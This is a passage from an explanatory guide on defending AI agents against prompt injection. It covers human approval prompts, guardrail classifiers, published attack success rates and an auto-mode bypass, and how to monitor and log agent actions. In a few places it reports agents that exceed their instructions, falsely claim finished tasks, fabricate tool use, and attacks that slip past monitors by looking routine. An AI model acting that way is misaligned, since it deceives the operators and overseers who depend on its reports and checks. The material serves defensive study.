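| The exact arguments of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

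In the invoice example, the last display quoted the user's restriction and showed the exact file and recipient. It stated above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries supporting that statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. After adjustment, the last display did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference could be chance. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each display.

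A clear display can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues, reports that an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence. In the approval study, every statement about consequences was correct. In practice, software would have to produce those statements, and that software missed about 11% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusted it would probably miss them too.

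Technical detail in a confirmation prompt can be as uninformative as a vague summary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be reversed and how. For the shop's refunds, the prompt could show the amount, the card, the customer's previous claims and the time left to cancel, beside the original email and photo.

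### How people respond to repeated requests

Claude Code users approve 93% of the actions they are asked to confirm, according to Anthropic's post on building auto mode, which hands many approvals to a classifier. Anthropic's August 2026 post puts the share at 97%. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic says users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

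A controlled test gives better evidence of inattention than the high approval rates, which don't prove it on their own because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

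Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the figure for commands shown late may partly reflect what kind of person clicks through 50 prompts. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and an operator shouldn't assume its own staff would do much better.

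Some people turn off confirmation prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts showed the command but not its effect on files.

People approve too much even in short sessions, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

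| How the participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Answered only the requests that a model passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model sent all seven excess actions to participants for confirmation, yet these participants blocked no more of them than the people who saw nearly twice as many prompts. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up.

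In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked to confirm. An operator that marks most actions "ask" likewise leaves the decisions to be made later, when the person confirming them is busy.

Yan tested an overeager agent without an attacker. Some of the extras, such as $12 travel insurance, could look useful, so approving them wasn't always a mistake from the participant's point of view. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so staff satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a confirmation step works.

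People are even worse at noticing an attack when they aren't asked to confirm an action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 303 people worked with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. That rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants in all three conditions.

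Watching an agent fail may not teach people to be careful either. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants were as willing to delegate tasks after seeing agents under attack as before, possibly because they hadn't recognised the attacks. In the somewhat more encouraging *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

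None of these studies measured how much a confirmation step reduces successful prompt injections. Measuring this would require attacking the same working agent with and without the step, using reviewers who see attacks as rarely as real staff do. The refusal rates show how people judge a request once they see it. These rates range from about 5% to 76%, depending on the display, the length of the session and how often the requests are hostile.

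### From 200 requests a day to ten

Suppose the shop grows until its agent makes 200 approval requests a day, and one in 2,000 is hostile. The reviewer then sees one attack every ten days. Now suppose the shop changes its rules so that a person reviews only ten requests a day, still including the hostile ones.

| | 200 requests a day | Ten requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
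| Time between attacks | 10 days | 10 days |
| Daily review time at 33 seconds each | 1 hour 50 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Legitimate requests refused each day, at 14% | 28 | 1.4 |

The 33-second and 14% figures come from the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study. With ten requests, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each, looking at the photo and phoning the customer, and finish within an hour. Reviewing 200 requests this way would take almost 17 hours.

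The shorter list doesn't stop many attacks by itself. The shop faces about 36 attacks a year. If its reviewer refuses 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, about 35 get through. At the testers' early rate of 17%, about 30 get through. At 76%, the refusal rate with the best display, about nine do, but that is probably optimistic because half of the requests in that study were hostile. Most of the benefit would have to come from better evidence and more time for each decision.

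Refusals need a second look as well. At the rates in the table, the reviewer with ten requests a day would refuse about 14 honest requests for every attack. If refusals were final, the shop would turn away many customers with broken kettles.

The shop can cut approval requests by limiting what an action can do, so that nobody needs to approve it. Sandboxing, for example, lets Claude Code run commands freely within set limits on files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would take the shop from 200 requests to 32. Anthropic doesn't report whether users judged the remaining prompts better. The shop could remove more requests by using standard replies for common questions and blocking actions it never wants.

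All of this assumes that the 190 requests the reviewer no longer sees are harmless even when an attacker has hijacked the agent. If the hostile request is one of them, the only person who might have caught it won't see it.

### Signs of failure, and remedies

A near-100% approval rate is a warning sign, but the shop can't interpret it without knowing how many requests were hostile. If one request in 2,000 is an attack, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.95% of requests. The shop can check whether staff catch bad requests by planting a test every week or two, such as a refund for an invented customer whose photo doesn't match the product. The harness marks the test request so that no money is paid if staff approve it. If they approve most of the planted requests, the confirmation step isn't protecting the shop.

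Decisions that take a few seconds are easier to interpret. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who had enough evidence to judge typically took more than half a minute to decide. Someone who approves a £90 refund in three seconds hasn't looked at the photo. The shop can record decision times and reduce the reviewer's load if the times fall.

The most serious mistake is asking a person to approve a summary that the agent wrote. If an attacker has hijacked the agent and it reports that the lid is cracked and the claim meets the policy, the reviewer is checking the attacker's account. That account can hide the attack, as final responses did in the 2026 competition. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. The shop's harness should fill in the recipient, amount and order details from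 its own records, and label the customer's email as outside text.

A delay helps with actions that can be reversed for a while. If the harness holds a £30 refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel it if three similar claims arrive from the same street. Customers wait a day longer for their money, and the delay achieves nothing if nobody reviews the held refunds.

For the largest sums, the shop can require a second person to approve the request. If each reviewer approves 24% of hostile requests and their mistakes are independent, both will approve about 6%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because both see the same display and may miss the same thing. The second reviewer should decide without knowing the first one's answer and check at least one fact from another source, for instance by calling the customer on the number in the order record.

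## Adding guardrails outside the model

Even when a person approves the riskier refunds, the shop agent does most of its work without review, including opening emails, reading order records and paying small refunds. Guardrails can check these steps automatically. Permissions already confine the agent to one customer's orders, so guardrails check whether a permitted refund or reply looks like the result of an attack.

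Most guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". Many of these classifiers are language models themselves, so an attacker can try to fool them too. Other guardrails are fixed rules in ordinary code.

| Guardrail | What it inspects | What it misses | What a false alarm costs the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier on input | The customer's email, before the agent reads it | Unfamiliar wording, and text that arrives later through a tool | An honest customer waits for staff to reply |
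| Probe on tool results | Order records, files and web pages that tools return | Unfamiliar wording | The agent stops halfway through a task, or continues with a warning |
| Classifier on outgoing tool calls | The action the agent is about to take | Harmful actions that look like part of the job | A refund that is due fails or needs a second try |
| Fixed check in code on output | The text about to leave the shop | Anything the rule doesn't describe exactly | Staff have to release a correct reply by hand |

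### Classifiers on incoming text

A text classifier scores each email by how much it resembles a prompt injection, and the harness holds back any email that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds back more legitimate email, because customers often write sentences that resemble injections, such as "Please ignore my last email and refund the blue kettle instead."

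*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures false alarms with NotInject, harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The Granite guardrail flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Neither ShieldGemma nor the paper's own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, flagged any. A false-alarm rate of zero is useful only if the guardrail also catches attacks, since one that never flags anything would achieve the same rate.

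Hostile emails are rare, so most of the emails that even a good classifier flags are legitimate. Suppose the shop receives 3,000 emails a month, three of them hostile, and its classifier catches all three while flagging 1% of the rest. Staff have to sort through 33 emails to find the three attacks. If the classifier flags 10% of legitimate emails, they have to sort through about 300.

### Probes on tool results

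A probe runs a similar check later in the loop, on each tool's output before the model acts on it. The shop needs one because a classifier on incoming email never receives the delivery notes and gift messages in the order records.

A detector that works well on ordinary prose may be unusable here. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and calculated how many tasks they would have stopped:

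| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of harmless outputs on τ-bench, an agent test whose tools return structured data. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one was a password confirmation. The detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so testing it on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

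One false alarm can stop a whole task, and most tasks involve several tool calls. If a detector has a 30.1% chance of flagging each output, independently of the others, a task with three outputs has a 66% chance (1 − 0.699^3) of at least one alarm. The detectors ranked in a similar order on both tests, so one that flags too much on one agent will probably do so on another. The shop should still run any candidate on a week of its own order records before buying it.

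The operator also chooses what happens after an alarm. The harness can withhold the text, stop the task or send the case to staff. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the probe adds a warning to the agent's input and lets the text through. A false alarm therefore does little to disrupt the task, but the response to a real attack depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to hijack.

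### Classifiers on outgoing tool calls

A classifier on outgoing tool calls judges what the agent is about to do, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack's wording. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting that takes over most approvals from the user, combines such a classifier with the probe. Anthropic describes how it handles a request:

1. The harness immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching, and edits to files inside the project.
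2. It sends other tool calls to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations and the tool results, where injections arrive.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it checks again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the classifier still objects, the harness blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way to do the task.
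5. After a permitted call runs, the probe scans the result before the agent reads it.

The second check is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

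After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so false alarms interrupt at most about 10% of sessions there.

Auto mode relies on the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. *Ajar* (2026), which tests how much unneeded access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's input. Allowing such calls is reasonable when the user is a programmer working on their own code, but it would be dangerous at the shop if the harness passed the customer's email to the agent as a user message, because auto mode would then treat an attacker's request as permission.

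The shop would have to write the user message itself, for example "Handle the next email under the refund policy", and deliver the email as a tool result. The classifier would then never receive the email. It could still flag an unusual destination or an excessive refund, but it couldn't check whether the customer had asked for a refund.

### Fixed checks in code on output

A fixed check compares outgoing text with something the operator knows in advance. The shop's harness could hold any reply that promises a refund different from the one it paid, or that contains a postcode other than the customer's. This code applies the same rule whatever an attacker writes. But the postcode check will raise a false alarm whenever the agent correctly confirms delivery of a gift to someone else's address.

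The strongest published result for such a check comes from a narrow test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented secrets in the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters switched off. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revised them based on the replies.

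Input screening, which combined a list of forbidden patterns with a language-model classifier, was the first added defence to have a critical leak, at round 39. The defences that relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself had their first critical leaks between rounds 49 and 277. Only the configurations with an output check, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, had no recorded leaks. The paper reports 15,000 attacks against these configurations, but the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

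This perfect score was almost inevitable, because the output check and the scoring both searched replies for exact matches. Both would have missed a secret that the model reworded or encoded, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only single messages typed by the user and didn't report how many legitimate replies the check would block. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company.

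The results for combined defences are more favourable to the measures other than the output check than the headline result suggests. With all of those measures in place but no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest severity score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the attacker obtained at most the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions.

An exact check is therefore a good way to stop exact copies of a known secret, such as a password. The operator can do better by keeping the secret out of the model's input, as the shop does with its credentials. For customer data, the main protection is limiting look-ups to the sender's own orders, and the output check is a backup.

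### Results with safeguards on and off

The most detailed comparison for a commercial model is in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attacked its models with and without safeguards in three settings. These are the results with extended thinking on:

| Setting and safeguard | Model | Successful attempts, off → on | Scenarios broken, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
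| Coding, probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% for both models. The attacker still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in 15 of 40 scenarios, because it had 200 tries at each. For Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the probes made almost no difference in coding. The success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

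Probes helped Opus 4.8 less in computer use, where they cut successful attempts by 28% but the attacker broke one more scenario than without them. The extra scenario is probably due to chance, since a scenario that breaks only once in several hundred tries may break in one run and not in the next. Still, the results show no sign that probes stop an attacker who has 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that safeguards helped the earlier Opus 4.6 only somewhat more, lowering the attack success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1% in a graphical interface.

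All of the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 were in one scenario. Without the probes, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. Since 200 of the attempts were in that scenario, its success rate was about 7.5%. With the probes on, the rate there was about 3.5%, compared with 0.25% overall. At 3.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, if attempts are independent. An operator whose agent does similar work would badly underestimate the risk by relying on the overall rate.

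The browser results are much better, but they reflect both the probes and the classifier that auto mode adds on outgoing actions, and the card doesn't report the two layers separately. With auto mode, successful attempts against Opus 4.8 fell from about 406 out of 1,290 to one. If the classifier had missed 5.7% of these attacks, as it did with the synthetic ones, it would have let about 23 through on its own. Either the probes stopped most of those, or the browser attacks were easier to detect.

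### What the settings and units mean for a buyer

The results don't show that browsing is safer than computer use, because the two tests also used different attackers. An automated attacker practised directly on the computer-use cases, while professional red-teamers attacked the browser agent. The card describes the browser test as adaptive but doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode itself.

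Which figure to use depends on how many times an attacker can try. The 2.09% rate per attempt suits an agent that visits an unfamiliar web page once. Anyone can email the shop repeatedly, so its owner should give more weight to the 15 of 40.

None of the three settings matches the shop's agent, which reads email and calls tools through text. Anthropic tested tool use on the Gray Swan attack set, but without safeguards, so the card doesn't show how much the probes would help the shop. The shop could reasonably expect some benefit but has no basis for assuming a 70% cut.

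The protected figures also may not apply to what the operator buys. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only with auto mode on, in products such as Claude Cowork. VentureBeat, writing about Opus 4.8, warns that a model accessed through Anthropic's programming interface lacks the product's safeguards. An operator that builds its own agent this way should start from the "off" figures.

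Default settings can cause the same problem. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, but agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK start in manual mode. An operator who wants auto mode in an unattended agent has to select it.

### Static tests flatter guardrails

Meta publishes guardrails that an operator can install around an agent. VentureBeat reports that two of them together, the PromptGuard 2 classifier and an auditor called AlignmentCheck, cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so this reduction may not hold against an attacker who keeps trying new wording until something gets through.

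*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, using an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. This difference of 20.1 percentage points fell to 11.5 when the agent used Llama 3.1 8B.

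PIGuard did well in the static test, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against a group of defences that includes it. It would also have stopped 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. A buyer who accepts many false alarms may therefore not get better security in return.

Some of the increase from 21.7% to 41.8% could come from how the researchers chose their cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from those where the model was vulnerable. Five of the seven defences work by changing the agent's prompt, retraining its model or planting hidden tests, so the average isn't specific to classifiers. He and colleagues were also promoting a defence of their own.

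The direction of the result is still credible because it agrees with other work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) found that most of 12 published defences failed against adaptive attackers. In the AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks also weakened most of the defences that had withstood a fixed attack.

He and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they judge text that the attacker wrote and can rewrite without changing the harmful goal. They say a defence should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't edit. Their method trains the model to make this check, and each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. Few operators can retrain a commercial model, but a classifier on outgoing tool calls applies a similar idea from outside the model.

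### Auto mode's zero, and an attack that got through

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of auto mode in Claude Code. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and that none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 either.

The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With no safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had only about two attacks to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a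 small true success rate.

OpenAI's results in the same test show more about what a guardrail can do. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that ran his code on a machine where Opus 5 was working in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate. In the runs behind that claim, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version and one variant each worked in three of five runs, and a second variant worked in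 four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general rate.

Crosley explains that Rehberger's attack doesn't contradict the zero, because it wasn't among the 72 scenarios. Each step of the attack also looked reasonable on its own, which is difficult for a classifier that judges one action at a time. In a few runs, according to Willison, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code, which is a far more serious false alarm than one that delays a refund.

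Using separate layers to check what comes in and what goes out makes an attack harder. Anthropic describes the two layers as failing independently because they check different things, but an attacker who makes a harmful action look like an ordinary part of the job is more likely to get past each of them. Multiplying the two miss rates can therefore underestimate how often an attack gets past both.

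### A useful filter or false comfort

Anthropic defends guardrails by comparing them with what operators would otherwise do, arguing that an imperfect classifier can still be much safer than letting an agent act unchecked. In its study of paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The test didn't involve prompt injection, but it suggests that a classifier catches more dangerous commands than a person who has stopped reading them.

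Guardrails can also improve after someone finds a weakness. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. In a second round, which included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Critics worry about how much trust people place in the results. Willison quotes an enthusiastic X user who said Anthropic should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Someone who believed that might give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and rely on the classifier to keep them apart. Anthropic warns that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

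The critics have the better argument about determined attackers, but a filter that stops only crude attacks is still worth having, because most hostile emails will probably be crude. Suppose the shop's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and receives 300 well-made hostile emails a month, which would compromise it about nine times. A guardrail that stopped 70% of the successful attacks would leave about three. If each compromise costs a £30 refund, the guardrail saves the shop almost £200 a month. But if each one could release the customer list, three a month would still be unacceptable.

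The shop should therefore set its permissions and refund limits as if the guardrail didn't exist. If it raised the daily refund limit from £200 to £2,000 because a supplier reports that its product blocks 99% of attacks, the first attacker to get past the guardrail could take ten times as much.

### What to ask a supplier

Published figures from different developers are hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat listed what four of them had disclosed. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI gave one robustness score in its GPT-5.5 system card, for known attacks through connectors to outside services. Google claimed Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no number, and Meta tested its guardrails on AgentDojo.

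A single score can be misread because a small drop can mean a large relative increase in successful attacks. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times as high.

An operator can get more useful answers by asking for the details behind the headline figure:

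| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What kind of agent did you test? | Probes stopped about 70% of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding but 28% in computer use. |
| How many attempts did the attacker get, and how many scenarios broke? | A low rate per attempt can hide a scenario that breaks for anyone who keeps trying. |
| Could the attacker see what the guardrail blocked and try again? | If not, the result covers only attacks that ignore the guardrail. |
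| How many harmless tool outputs did it flag, and how many tasks did it stop? | A low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose doesn't carry over to an agent's data. |
| Who chose the attacks, ran the test and paid for it? | A supplier can test its own product honestly and still miss attacks that an outsider would try. |
| Do these results apply to the exact product and settings we are buying? | The model alone may come without the safeguards that produced the figure. |

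VentureBeat advises buyers to get the last answer in writing and to treat any kind of agent without a published rate as untested. The operator should also ask what the guardrail does if it crashes or takes too long to respond. If the harness then lets every tool call through, an attacker may be able to bypass the guardrail just by overloading it. The shop would do better to hold refunds and replies until the guardrail is working again, even though customers would have to wait.

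## Monitoring the agent and stopping it

Some attacks will get past the permissions, the reviewer and the guardrails. Monitoring can shorten those compromises and leave a record of what the attacker did.

Under the shop's £200 daily refund limit, a patient attacker could take £6,000 in a month, but only £400 if staff notice after two days. Monitoring does much less to prevent compromises, because it helps only when staff spot an attacker's failed attempts and block the sender before one succeeds.

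Even a short compromise can be serious, since one email can leak a customer's address and an alarm can't undo the leak. The record still helps, because it shows whose address leaked. Without it, the shop might have to warn all 40,000 customers.

### What to record

The harness should write the log, because it handles every tool call and an attacker's text can't persuade it to leave something out. For each session, the shop would record:

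| Record | Example | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Content the agent read, with its source | A delivery note that the customer typed | Where the injected text came from |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and result | A £30 refund on one order | What the agent did |
| The identity used | The credential, and the customer whose email prompted the call | Whose data the attacker could reach |
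| Approvals | Who approved a refund, when, and what the screen showed | Whether the attack fooled a reviewer |
| Blocked attempts | A refused look-up of another customer's order | What the attacker tried first |
| Notes saved for later | A remark added to an order record | Which later sessions the attack could affect |
| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |

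Help Net Security's *Engineering trust* recommends that every action carry the identity of the user who started it, and that operators log hand-offs between agents. The shop has one such hand-off, in which the reading model passes a form to the acting model. A poisoned note saved to an agent's memory can reload in every later session, so a Sophos author writing for SC Media advises treating each write to memory as a security event.

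The log should be kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't alter. Otherwise a hijacked agent could delete it, as the patching agent does in the Australian Signals Directorate's insider scenario. The shop also needs to keep the log for months, because failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In the production system that *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes, people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice past failures. Since the log will contain names and addresses, few people should have access to it.

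The agent's own summary can't replace a record of its tool calls, because a hijacked agent may conceal the attack, and agents also misreport their work when nobody is attacking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished tasks they haven't, and *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) covers agents that fabricate tool use. If a summary mentions one £30 refund, staff need the tool call records to check that.

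### Fixed alarms

A fixed alarm goes off when a specific forbidden event occurs. In the example, these events would include a call to a tool the shop has removed, a connection to an unlisted address, or use of the agent's credential from another machine. A single refused look-up would be a less reliable trigger because honest customers mistype order numbers, so three refusals in one session would be better.

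The shop can also plant a canary, which is a decoy record or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. One example is an invented customer's order. If the agent reads that order, the check on look-ups has failed.

Grafana Labs, a software company, learned of an intrusion in April 2025 when its canary tokens raised an alert, according to the company's *Lessons from that security incident when everything went wrong*. The intruder wasn't a hijacked agent, but canary tokens work the same way no matter who or what triggers them.

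### Departures from a baseline

Fixed alarms miss attacks that use only permitted actions, such as an undeserved £30 refund. To find those, the shop can compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline, such as the usual number of refunds a day or tool calls per email. A jump from 12 refunds a day to 40 is worth investigating, although the cause may be a batch of badly packed kettles rather than an attack.

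In September 2026, authors from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance on monitoring agents. They recommend starting with the highest-risk agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* points out that those agents are already running while the data comes in. If an attack happens during that period, the rules could also end up treating it as normal. The shop could avoid much of this danger by having staff approve every refund and reply until the rules are tuned.

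AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. Gee Rittenhouse, a lead author, oversees AWS's security products, and AWS's *Agentic security* promotes one of them, GuardDuty, as already providing the monitoring the guidance calls for. Neither account of the guidance gives a measured detection rate or evidence that 30 days is enough. A month would cover a shop's weekly sales pattern but miss seasonal changes such as Christmas trade.

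A baseline also goes out of date. AWS warns that model updates, revised instructions and new tools can all change an agent's behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) calibrated a monitor on one small open model and used it on another doing matched tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It scored 0.527 at separating good runs from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the score to 0.885. The shop should therefore expect to relearn its baseline whenever it changes models.

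The same study found that short failures are harder to catch. On the same long research task and with the same allowance for false alarms, the monitor detected 57% of failures when the agent ran on a Qwen model and 38% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Qwen agent typically took eight steps after a failure began, and the Gemini agent took four. Among failures of matched length, the two detection rates were nearly equal. Stealing a customer's address may take only two steps, a look-up and an email, which would give this kind of monitor few steps to analyze.

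### Review by another model

An operator can also have a language model read the log and flag suspicious sessions. The model can find patterns that no fixed rule describes, but even a capable one may miss most problems. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the strongest model judge found 13% of false claims of success when allowed to flag 10% of runs. A much simpler statistical classifier found 72% under the same limit, though half of its flags were false alarms. The paper therefore recommends using the classifier to choose which runs people should check, not as a monitor that works alone.

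Monitors that are cheap to run can look more effective than they are. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes one that improved results by 23 percentage points by stopping doubtful tasks, but stopping the same number of tasks at random would have improved them by about 19 points.

Both papers tested how well monitors catch mistakes, so they don't show how well such monitors would detect an attack. An attacker can also write text aimed at the reviewing model. The shop can reduce this danger by giving the reviewer the tool calls without the customer's email or the agent's explanations, as with the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode.

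### Fifty false alarms a day

As with the classifier on incoming email, most of a detector's alarms will be false because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's agent grows to 5,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, or one every two days. A detector that catches 90% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 50 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every two days.

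If p is the share of actions that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With these figures, about 0.9% of alarms would be real, or one in 112. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take someone more than four hours a day. Catching every hostile action would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. A buyer should therefore usually care more about the false-alarm rate than about the last few percentage points of detection.

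A fixed alarm on a rare event can do better although it catches less. The figures in the second column are assumptions chosen to show the effect:

| | General detector | Fixed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions caught | 90% | 40% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False alarms | 50 a day | 1 every 20 days |
| True alarms | 1 every 2.2 days | 1 every 5 days |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 80% |

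Staff can investigate every fixed alarm properly and have good reason to take each one seriously. The general detector's alarms are more useful in combination, such as when three weak signals occur in one session.

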